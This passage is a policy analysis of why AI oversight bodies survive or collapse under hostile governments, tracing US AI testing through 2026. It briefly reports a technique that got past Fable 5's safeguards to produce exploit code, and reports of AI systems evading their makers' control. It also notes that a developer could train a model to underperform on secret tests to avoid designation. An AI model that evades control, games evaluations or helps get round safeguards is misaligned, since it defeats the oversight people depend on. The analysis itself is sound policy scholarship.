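Real institutions do not grow in a straight line. The American and British institutes each took about a year to publish a first test, so a new body may provide little usable oversight in its early months. If the first year of a three-year build counted for nothing, the average would fall only from 33 to 31 percent, because capacity is small in that year. The average would fall much further if the body were useless until it was nearly complete.

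A single number also hides differences between legal authority, money, staff and company cooperation, which take different amounts of time to build and dismantle. It can't represent conversion either, so the model can't show whether alternating governments entrench particular values.

Average capacity is a reasonable measure of protection if a dangerous model is equally likely to appear at any time. In practice, governments may build capacity in response to a danger, so they would have more of it when it is needed than the average suggests. They may also respond too late, in which case capacity would be too low when it is needed, even if the average over forty years is high.

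The least realistic assumption is that governments come in two fixed types, one that always builds oversight capacity and one that always dismantles it. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order but later asked Congress for more than twice as much money for the testing centre. In the model, capacity can recover only after an election.

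## Why some reforms survive hostile governments

Governments often leave in place policies that they fought against. Republicans campaigned against the Affordable Care Act (ACA), Barack Obama's 2010 health insurance law, in four national elections, but could not repeal it even after winning the White House and both chambers of Congress. Trump, however, revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Part of the difference is legal, since the ACA is a statute and Biden's policy was an order, but Congress has repealed statutes too. Political scientists explain much of the rest by who would lose from repeal and whether those people know it.

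### How a policy builds its own defenders

Policy feedback occurs when a policy in force changes the interests and resources of the groups that later defend or attack it. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) describes two main ways this happens. A policy gives people resources and incentives, and it gives them information and cues for interpreting politics. A pensioner, for example, has an income to protect, and each monthly payment is a reminder of where it comes from.

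The expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, followed the usual sequence. The ACA paid states to cover many more adults. Millions of people gained insurance, and hospitals began to receive payment for patients who previously could not pay. Hospitals, insurers and state governors then had a reason to lobby for the programme. They also made plans that assumed it would continue, such as hiring hospital staff or writing the federal money into state budgets. After a few years, repeal would have left these groups worse off than if the expansion had never happened. The political scientist Eric Patashnik, in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, credited Medicaid with helping to save the whole ACA.

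Other parts of the ACA did not last. Scheffler (2024) calls them the law's "ghosts" and notes that Congress or the courts removed some before they took effect. One was the Independent Payment Advisory Board, an expert panel meant to hold down Medicare spending. Congress abolished it in 2018, before any president had appointed a member. The board's benefits would have been spread thinly across all taxpayers, while doctors and hospitals could work out what they stood to lose. An AI testing body is more like the board than like Medicaid in this respect.

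Pierson's 1994 book *Dismantling the Welfare State?* applied the theory to Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, who both cut welfare much less than they had hoped. Cutting a benefit immediately hurts a known group in return for a small gain to everyone else. According to a review published by the Independent Institute, both governments tried to get round this by obscuring or delaying the losses, cutting benefits for some recipients but not others, and compensating the recipients with the most public support. Thatcher had more success with Britain's earnings-related state pension, which her government cut back in 1986. It had begun only in 1978, so few retired people depended on it.

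The pattern of gains and losses is reversed when a government repeals AI oversight. Ending a reporting duty immediately benefits a few companies, while the public loses a protection that most people had never noticed. A hostile government therefore has little need to hide the cut or compensate anyone, and the Trump administration issued a fact sheet to take credit for its own.

### One reform that lasted and one that collapsed

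Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows several major American reforms, including changes to taxes, farm subsidies and airline regulation, after Congress passed them. Most were meant to benefit the general public, often against the wishes of organised groups, so they resemble AI oversight more closely than pensions do.

Airline deregulation lasted. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes American airlines could fly and what they could charge. Congress then phased out these controls, and the board closed at the start of 1985. Airlines reorganised their networks around hub airports and bought aircraft to suit them, new carriers entered the market, and several of the old ones failed. Airlines that had built their business on free pricing did not want the controls back. *Creating Competitive Markets* (2007), a book on the politics of regulatory reform, describes how this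 kind of disruption breaks up old interest groups and allows a new coalition to form in support of the change.

The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 protected elderly people against very large medical bills and added prescription drugs to their public insurance. Congress made the elderly pay for all of it, partly through a surtax of up to $800 a person in 1989, and the drug benefit was to start later. Many of the better-off retirees who owed the surtax already had similar cover from a former employer. They protested, and Congress repealed most of the law in late 1989, about 17 months after it was enacted. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Sustaining Health Care Reform* used this case in 2010 as a warning for the ACA, whose main benefits were also several years away.

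Patashnik's explanation, as he summarised it for the Niskanen Center, is that reforms last when they create supporters with a stake in them, lead people to make investments that are hard to reverse, and divide or weaken their opponents. Airline deregulation did all of these. The Medicare law gave its opponents a tax bill before it gave its supporters a benefit. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, drew a similar lesson from the book about federal purchasing, that reforms last best when they change institutions or the way officials make policy. (Kelman had led the 1990s purchasing reforms that the book examines.)

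But the reform that lasted abolished an oversight body, so policy feedback can also protect deregulation. If AI companies spend years building products and release schedules that assume no government test, they will have something to lose when a later government proposes one. This could explain why the next attempt at oversight would start from a worse position, which the ratchet claim does not otherwise explain. The effect would take time, though, and companies that had been free of Biden's reporting duty for a few months had hardly reorganised around its absence.

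### How often agencies and programmes end

Studies of how long public bodies last at first seem to contradict each other. Herbert Kaufman, in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), took 175 federal agencies that existed in 1923 and checked which of them were still there in 1973. Only 27 had gone, about 15 percent. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, listed 426 agencies created from 1946 onwards and found that 251 had ended by 1997. (The article gives this as 62 percent, but the division comes to 59, the figure that The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* printed.)

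Most of the gap arises because the studies covered different agencies. Kaufman compared two snapshots fifty years apart, so he missed any agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. This could have left out many short-lived agencies. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, traced 63 federal bodies created in the first years of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, from 1933 to 1936, and found that just over half lasted no more than 12 years. Kaufman's sample also came from executive departments and included many bodies that performed core functions of the state, which are probably safer than most. He admitted that the sample leaned heavily towards continuity.

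The two authors also defined the end of an agency differently. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff carried on. Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 but passed its remaining work to a new board in the Transportation Department. The closure of the Bureau of Mines that year was more complete. The new Republican majority refused to fund it, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs within three months.

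| Study | What it followed | Period | Share that ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 agencies existing in 1923 | 1923 to 1973 | 15% |
| Lewis | 426 agencies created after 1945 | 1946 to 1997 | 59% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 New Deal bodies | 1933 to 2007 | 75% |
| Berry, Burden and Howell | Domestic programmes created since 1971 | First 20 years of each | About 15% |

In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied spending programmes instead of agencies. They found that a programme was more at risk the more the party make-up of Congress differed from that of the Congress that created it. In Patashnik's summary for the Niskanen Center, a programme had about a 1 percent chance of outright termination in each of its first ten years, and a 4 to 5 percent chance of ending or changing substantially, but became much safer after that. Lewis's figures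 imply that about 4 percent of agencies ended each year, but he counted many reorganisations as endings, so the two studies' findings may be closer than their headline numbers suggest.

Lewis used survival analysis, as Thrower did for executive orders, to estimate how politics affects an agency's risk of ending. The risk was about 67 percent higher when the sitting president belonged to a different party from the president in office when the agency began. It was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as under divided government. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

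The US centre had none of these advantages in January 2025. If the effects multiply, as Lewis's model assumes, its risk of abolition was nearly seven times that of a statutory agency with a friendly president and a divided government. Its survival is only one case, and Lewis excluded offices too small to be listed in the government's official manual. Under his definition, the centre would count as having survived even though its name and duties changed, because it stayed inside NIST.

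Lewis found that the risk of an agency being terminated was about 46 percent higher under Republican presidents, even after allowing for whether the president was friendly to the agency. On its own, this result suggests that alternation between the parties would favour deregulation by reducing the number of agencies. But in his other models, which use ideology scores instead of party, more conservative presidents seem to lower the risk, so the party result is weak evidence for a ratchet. The total number of agencies also grew steadily over the period, as governments kept creating new ones.

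Democratic presidents and Congresses closed 83 percent of the New Deal bodies that ended, while Reagan, who had promised to cut the bureaucracy, closed none. Many had finished their work when the Depression passed. The eight created by executive or departmental order lasted 8.5 years on average, compared with 31.3 years for the others, but Boin and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of legal origin after controlling for other factors. With only eight such bodies, their study could easily have missed a real effect, so it is only weak evidence against Lewis's finding about statutes.

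Slow rebuilding can protect an agency. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, model politicians who learn about an agency from its occasional failures. Closing the agency is irreversible and replacing it is expensive, so a politician has reason to wait for more evidence. On this reasoning, the years it takes to build an AI testing team should make a cautious opponent reluctant to disperse one. This applies only to an opponent who thinks the government might need the team later. Someone who wants no federal testing at all would see the long rebuilding time as another reason to disperse it.

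### Who would defend AI oversight

Few people gain visibly from AI oversight. If testers find that a model would help someone make a pathogen and the developer fixes it, nobody knows that they were protected. Patashnik makes the same point about public health rules, which can save many lives without creating a group of people who know they were saved. The visible gains go mostly to specialists. Security officials learn what a model can do before an enemy uses it, and developers get a free second look at their safeguards. The benefit to developers helps explain why technology companies lobbied for the US institute in 2024.

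The few frontier developers pay most of the costs of oversight, and each can calculate what a delayed release or a disclosed weakness would cost. Most of what they have spent on compliance would give them little reason to defend a mandate. Biden's reporting duty drew mainly on tests that the large companies were running anyway. California's transparency law requires companies to publish safety frameworks, but Bullock points out that xAI complies with a document that describes its practices only in cursory terms. A law that costs so little to obey will probably provoke less resistance, but it will also leave companies with little to lose from repeal.

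A developer that has spent heavily on safety might still want rules that force its rivals to do the same. Campaign spending in the 2026 elections suggests the industry is divided in this way. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light national regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety bill. Meta set up its own funds. On the other side, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart started a network called Public First, aiming to raise $50 million. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to the network's advocacy arm in February 2026.

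By these early figures, the opponents of stricter rules had at least twice as much money. Patashnik associates divided opponents with lasting reforms, so Anthropic's donation matters for more than the amount. But no federal mandate created this division, so it isn't policy feedback. A safety movement that gets a large share of its campaign money from one developer would also be in trouble if that developer changed its mind.

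The public supports oversight much more than campaign donors do. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 percent of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development, while 9 percent preferred faster development. Patashnik doubts that such polls predict much. People often have no settled views on a complicated policy when it passes, whereas interest groups know exactly how it affects them. A majority that wants rules in general may not notice when a president ends a quarterly report to the Commerce Department.

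The people most likely to form a constituency for AI oversight are those who would make a living from it. Independent evaluators such as METR have the knowledge, but they are small, and many depend on grants and on developers' willingness to give them access. Safety staff inside the companies know even more, but they take a serious risk if they publicly defend a rule their employer opposes. The draft Great American AI Act would not reduce that risk much. Bullock complains that the bill protects only staff who report a breach of federal law, when dangerous work on AI may be legal.

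Insurers could become allies of AI oversight because they need to know how risky a system is before they can price a policy. In late 2025, several American insurers instead asked state regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business cover. An insurer that can exclude a risk has less reason to care how well anyone controls it. This would probably change if courts regularly held developers liable for harm, since developers would then want cover and insurers would want audit evidence before selling it.

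Auditors are a stronger case because a law that requires audits creates paying customers for them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the collapse of Enron, made large American companies pay auditors to check their internal financial controls. Companies complained about the cost, and Congress later exempted many smaller ones, but the requirement on large companies has outlasted several changes of government. An AI audit requirement might also survive in a reduced form.

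Auditors benefit from keeping audits compulsory, but not necessarily from keeping them strict. Illinois has passed a law under which developers choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects auditors there to compete to cause their clients the least trouble, unless a regulator can set standards and revoke licences. A large auditing industry could therefore end up defending a requirement that no longer protects anyone.

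### The case that oversight creates its own enemies

Oversight may be a particularly bad candidate for policy feedback. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in 1980 that when a policy's benefits are widely spread and its costs fall on a few, the few have far more reason to organise than the many. Reformers can still win for a while, usually after a scandal or disaster, but then the public loses interest and the regulated companies remain. Patashnik and his colleague Kent Weaver treat this combination as a warning sign that a policy will struggle to last. *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, by Patashnik and Zelizer, developed the point in 2013 using the ACA and the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. It argued that other scholars had paid too little attention to how fragile inherited policies can be.

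The history of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau suggests that a reform is easier to weaken when its beneficiaries are not organised. Congress created the bureau in the Dodd-Frank Act and let it draw its money from the Federal Reserve to protect it from hostile budget-writers. In February 2025 its acting director told staff to stop nearly all their work, and that July Congress cut the limit on its funding by almost half. The bureau was by then more than a decade old and had returned billions of dollars to consumers, but most of them had received small sums and had no organisation to speak for them.

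The pattern has important exceptions, such as the Clean Air Act of 1970. The act imposes large costs on carmakers and power companies to benefit the whole public, yet its main requirements have survived every president since, including several who tried to weaken them. Businesses that profited from the act helped it survive. Makers of catalytic converters, which clean car exhaust, formed a trade association in 1976 and have generally supported tighter limits. The act also lets private citizens sue polluters, or the government when it fails to do what the act requires. Wilson's argument therefore describes the starting position of AI oversight well, but a law can change who has a reason to organise.

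### Designs that would change the balance

A statute would help most directly. By Lewis's estimates, it would roughly halve the risk to a body like the US centre. It would also let members of the committees that write the centre's law and budget become its patrons. Support from both parties helps too. Patashnik cites research by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who found that a law passed by the whole of one party is more likely to be repealed than one that drew half its votes from each party. The Great American AI Act has a sponsor from each party, though the Republican's support was given in exchange for a three-year ban on many state AI laws.

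The draft would also move the US centre out of NIST and make it a separate regulator. The New Deal evidence gives some reason for caution, because bodies outside existing departments were at greater risk at first and became safer only after about five and a half years. A small office may need the protection of a larger agency while it finds allies. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, examined whether agencies that Congress had insulated from the president lasted longer than others, and worried about what their durability would mean for presidents who could not direct them. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter*, fixed terms for an agency's leaders offer much less insulation than they did when he wrote.

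Fees can give the companies that pay them a reason to want an agency to work well, provided they get something for their money. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration to review new medicines faster, and Congress has renewed the arrangement every five years. If the US centre charged developers for a test they needed before selling to the government or a bank, closing the centre would deprive them of a useful service. A fee for filing reports would only add to the cost of oversight and give developers another reason to oppose it. Fees also create a risk of capture, because an agency that depends on its customers may hesitate to fail them.

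Mandatory audits would do more to create an organised constituency. The draft act gives the centre power to grant and withdraw auditors' licences, which would partly address the worry about lax auditors. But Bullock finds that while the centre could penalise a developer for refusing to hire an auditor or hand over records, the bill is unclear about what happens if the auditor finds the safeguards inadequate. With this gap, the auditing profession would have a secure income but not much effect on safety.

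A private right to sue protects a law when the government loses interest in enforcing it. Illinois gave its residents such a right in its 2008 law on fingerprints and face scans, and Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a single case. Law firms now have a strong interest in keeping the law, but the cost also gave businesses a reason to fight it. After the state's highest court ruled in 2023 that every scan could count as a separate violation, the legislature limited each person to one award but left the right to sue in place. A similar right against AI developers who skipped a required audit would keep some pressure on them even if a president removed all the US centre's staff.

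The features that make a law durable also tend to make it harder to pass, because companies fight harder against a law they expect to live with for decades. Scheffler partly blames such "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs" for the parts of the ACA that disappeared. In AI policy, a private right to sue would probably lose a bill the most support, and a transparency duty with no regulator to enforce it would lose the least. A legislator who cannot get everything might do best to start with compulsory audits and add stronger powers once auditors have organised. They could start to do so within a year or two.

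Timing may matter as much as design. Patashnik advises governments to make a policy last at least ten years if its beneficiaries are scattered, because the policy can take that long to acquire defenders. Biden's AI order was in force for less than fifteen months.

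## How a security scare brought federal AI testing back in 2026

Biden's AI order ended before it had time to gain defenders. Yet about sixteen months later, with no election in between, federal testing of AI models expanded again under the president who had revoked the order. The trigger was Mythos, a model Anthropic introduced in April 2026 that could find and exploit hidden flaws in real software without human help.

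### From Mythos to a cancelled signing

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Anthropic at first limited access to Mythos to a small group of critical infrastructure companies, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. This also gave the government much more time than it would have had if anyone could have bought access in April.

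The danger fitted the administration's existing priorities. In 2025 the administration had told the US centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and Mythos's hacking ability was easy to demonstrate. Officials could respond to it without accepting any forecast about AI escaping human control.

They started quickly. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, that it had worked with the government on its new approach for ten weeks, so the work began in the second half of April. In May the US centre signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in 2024, so five large developers had now promised it access.

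Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but called off the signing, saying the order could have hurt American competitiveness, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. He signed a revised version on 2 June. The draft had offered the government up to 90 days with a new model, and the final order offers 30. Davis Wright Tremaine found no other substantive difference, though Axios described the draft's requirements as stricter.

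A source told Axios that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, had secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, also pressed for a clause ruling out licensing. If the law firm is right about the draft, they had already won on licensing by May, and the last argument was about sixty days.

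The 60-day difference between a 90-day and a 30-day window matters a good deal at the current pace of AI progress. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November, they grow by about 77 percent in 90 days and by about 21 percent in 30. A company that waited three months would release a model that its rivals had largely caught up with. But a shorter window gives testers less time. The American and British institutes called their 2024 findings on Claude preliminary partly because they had run short of time.

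### How Executive Order 14409 works

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), contains the testing provisions, which cover only "advanced cyber capabilities". Trump gave the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning secret tests for comparing models, and to choose the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, which gathers electronic intelligence and protects classified networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

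A developer can ask for a decision while it is still working on a model. If the NSA designates the model, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can look for weaknesses in their own systems early. Developers do not need government approval to release a model, and a company that skips every step breaks no law.

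The licensing clause is narrow. It only bars reading section 3 as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That prevents agencies from gradually turning the voluntary scheme into a licence. But Congress could still pass a licensing law, a later president could sign a different order, and an agency could use any powers it has under other statutes, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

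Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would share newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. It also describes a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, towards security against attack.

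Critics of the order's design mostly object to how much it leaves to the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the same agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. The idea is sensible, but another assessor would use up part of an already short 30-day window.

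The threshold is also hard to set. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen warns that if the definition is too narrow, dangerous models will escape review, and if it is too broad, the work will exhaust the few people able to do it. A model that looks unremarkable on its own may also become a potent hacking tool once connected to other software. Ferren, in a separate commentary in the same piece, expects American developers to take part, if only to avoid tougher rules later, but doubts that this will hold attackers back for long. Researchers have already reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about software flaws with models that anyone can download.

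### The export controls on Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, to the public. It gave a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to selected Glasswing partners. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

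The government did not publish the order, but a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that act, Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, but never one this broad. A year earlier, it had announced the repeal of Biden's export controls on AI on the grounds that they would stifle innovation.

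Anthropic said the cause was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that all the other models it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also leads to more refusals of harmless requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

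Nearly all of these details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the flaw sound minor, and the government has given no public account of its own. Some observers suspected officials were singling the company out, because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February. But DW reported that OpenAI also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. That suggests a wider worry about hacking, though a request is much milder than an order.

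The episode complicates the claim that oversight is faster to end than to create. The Commerce Department imposed an unprecedented restriction with one letter, and lifting it took 18 days. A government can restrict a model as quickly as it can revoke an order if a statute already gives it the power to do so.

Judging whether the restriction makes sense is the slow part, because it requires people who can test the model. Researchers from the US centre tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. Their work presumably made it easier for officials to lift the controls. Without testers, a government with the same legal power would have had to rely on the company's word or leave the ban in place.

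On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, computing power for tests, and staff to work alongside the testers. These promises are voluntary, but Anthropic was in a weak negotiating position because it had just lost its best product for 18 days. Davis Wright Tremaine had already asked whether officials might use the early-access scheme to extract concessions from developers.

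Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described what existed in the meantime as "an ad hoc regulatory environment".

### A secret framework and a public accord

Agencies finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. A White House official said industry partners would meet at the White House on 4 August to discuss it, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*,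 2026).

There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and avoid designation, and a foreign intelligence service could learn what the NSA can detect. This does not explain why the rules for taking part should also be secret. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. Secrecy gives large companies that have read the rules an advantage over small ones, which have to plan their releases without knowing them.

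In September, reports of AI systems evading their makers' control caused a second wave of alarm. Trump responded with a voluntary accord, which he signed on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", let internal and external auditors examine them, and set up board committees to read the auditors' reports.

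Trump called the accord "morally binding" and promised to name someone to oversee it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's (2026) Associated Press report, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They noted that the companies were already doing some of what they had agreed to. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told them that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Earlier the same day, Trump had said he would never stifle AI's growth.

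The accord may still matter even though it has no legal force. Its text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". If six large companies hire outside auditors, those auditors could later defend an audit requirement. But if the audits are weak, the companies could cite them as a reason not to pass anything stronger. By November the administration had still not said how it would monitor compliance, according to an AP report carried by ABC News.

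### Who directs the testers

On 29 September Trump also signed the "super intelligence" order that led to the US centre's latest name, CAISSI, though the centre's listed duties barely changed. The order gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition of the term for Congress. For now, it means whatever the law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

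The centre's chain of command changed more. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help run the centre, so White House involvement probably dates from around the time Mythos appeared.

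On 8 November, the AP, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politicians could soften or bury unwelcome findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. The centre was poorly funded and needed a patron, but an informal arrangement has no written rules to protect testers whose results embarrass that patron.

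The AP found that the publishing halt Senator Budd had questioned was still in place in November. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the halt began no earlier than mid-June. OpenAI wanted the centre to have more money and support, which fits the earlier pattern of large developers defending it.

### The 2023 and 2026 arrangements compared

The table groups each period's arrangements together because neither executive order alone accounted for all of its period's oversight. The 2023 column covers Biden's order and the AI Safety Institute, and the 2026 column covers Trump's order, the centre, the accord and the export controls.

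| | 2023 arrangement | 2026 arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Very large models, and dangers including weapons, hacking and loss of human control | Hacking ability under the order; biological and chemical risks too in the centre's tests; general controls under the accord |
| Legal force | Compulsory reports from developers; voluntary government testing | Voluntary testing and audits; compulsory export controls for 18 days |
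| Who tests | Developers, who reported their results, and the institute | The NSA and partner agencies in secret, the centre on unclassified tests, and auditors the companies choose |
| What is public | The reporting threshold and some test results, but not companies' reports | The order and the accord, but not the threshold or the framework; no new research from the centre by November |
| What a successor could revoke | The order, in a day; the institute, by a Commerce decision | The order and framework, in a day; the centre, by a Commerce decision; not the export control statute |

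The 2026 arrangement is weaker in one respect, because companies no longer have to tell the government anything about a model before releasing it. But it may be stronger in another, because Trump's order lets the government run secret tests on the model itself if the developer agrees. Under Biden's order, the government mostly received developers' own test results.

The next president could cancel Executive Order 14409 as quickly as Trump cancelled Biden's order, and with less public argument, since few people know what the framework contains. A president who wanted stricter oversight would have the Fable 5 controls as a precedent, and the statute that probably authorised them, but one who disliked such controls could choose not to use them.

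### What was left to build on

Officials finished the framework about four months after Mythos arrived. The AI Safety Institute had taken about a year to go from its announcement to its first published test. The comparison makes the later effort look better than it was, because a framework is only a plan for testing and nobody outside the government can check whether the classified tests work. Even so, officials did not have to start from nothing.

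The centre was the most useful thing they inherited. It had kept its evaluation work through the 2025 renaming, as Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported. Its staff already knew how to test models before release, and its 2024 agreements gave the government a pattern to follow with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic said its new commitments built on nearly two years of testing with government partners. The government could therefore ask Anthropic for more access without first having to establish that access was possible.

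Biden had also started work on classified testing. His October 2024 national security memorandum gave the NSA 120 days to develop rapid, classified tests of whether AI models could assist cyberattacks, in coordination with the AI Safety Institute. It is unclear how much of this work the NSA had completed by 2026, but Trump's order gave the agency a similar task, and its AI Security Center had existed since 2023.

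The government still had a working core for testing models, but its capacity to repair the software those models could attack was depleted. CISA had lost a third of its staff. In his commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren suggests that the Treasury may have received such a prominent role because it was one of the few places with capacity left. If so, the cuts did not prevent a quick response, but they moved part of it to a finance ministry.

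### Two older ratchets that turn the other way

The return of testing looks less surprising given two theories from the 1980s, which both predict that government control tends to grow. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), Higgs traced the growth of the US government through two world wars and the Depression. In each crisis, the public demands action and officials take on new powers. Officials later give up only some of these powers, because new agencies acquire staff and clients, courts approve what they might once have rejected, and people get used to a larger government.

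Higgs focused more on authority than on spending, because a legal power can survive for years with almost no spending. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act during the First World War, and Franklin Roosevelt used it in 1933 to close the country's banks. Biden's reporting requirement similarly relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law.

Bardach and Kagan developed the idea of a "regulatory ratchet" in *Going by the Book* (1982), from a study of inspectors and the businesses they regulate. An accident or scandal leads legislators to demand stricter rules. An official who later removes a rule risks blame if someone is hurt, but gets little credit for the money saved. Rules therefore accumulate, even when some no longer make sense. A series of small scandals can be enough to cause this, without a national emergency.

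Higgs's theory fits the first half of the 2026 story well. A frightening capability appeared, and an administration committed to cutting regulation gave security agencies a new role in assessing private products. The theory fits the Fable 5 controls less neatly, because the government itself withdrew them within three weeks. But the government kept the power it had shown to take a commercial model off the market with a letter, and Anthropic's promises of closer cooperation remained in place after the ban ended, which resembles Higgs's partial retreat on a very small scale.

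But his theory is about what remains once the fear has gone, and in December 2026 it had not gone. The order came with no new money and no new statute. If developers stopped volunteering their models for testing next year, little would remain except the precedent and whatever the testers had learned.

The blame that Bardach and Kagan describe may help explain the Fable 5 directive. An official who ignored Amazon's report would have been in serious trouble if an attacker later used the same technique, while Anthropic and its customers bore the losses from the ban. Their idea of accumulation also fits, since a developer now deals with testing agreements, a secret framework and an accord, each added without removing the earlier ones. But these arrangements are voluntary, and Bardach and Kagan were worried about rigid rules. Their book is fairly sympathetic to private regulation as an alternative,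 so they might have counted the accord as an escape from the ratchet.

Trump's revocation of Biden's order is a problem for both theories. Officials removed a protection in a day without obvious political damage, probably because no disaster had made the public attached to it. The ratchet that Bardach and Kagan describe depends on voters remembering why a rule exists, but Biden's reporting requirement came from a forecast of danger rather than an accident they could remember.

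The return was incomplete. Compulsory reporting did not come back, the order covers a narrower range of dangers, and opponents of licensing got their objection written into the text. A believer in a deregulatory ratchet could cite these gaps as evidence, but they are also what one would expect from an administration that had never wanted compulsory reporting. It would take a later government that wanted a compulsory duty, and found it harder to impose than Biden did, to show that the 2025 teardown lowered the starting point. The 2026 return does show that a government hostile to oversight may rebuild some of it of its own accord, if a danger is visible enough and affects something the government already cares about.

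Secrecy could weaken both of the older ratchets, which depend on somebody noticing and objecting when a government gives up a power or drops a protection. Hardly anyone would know if the NSA stopped running a classified test.

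## State AI laws as a buffer and federal attempts to override them

For 346 days after Trump revoked Biden's order, no American government required developers of the largest AI models to report on their safety. On 1 January 2026, a California law took effect that makes developers of models above 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden had used, publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Five months later, Bullock notes, two members of Congress copied parts of that law almost word for word into a draft federal bill. The draft would also have stopped California from enforcing its own version.

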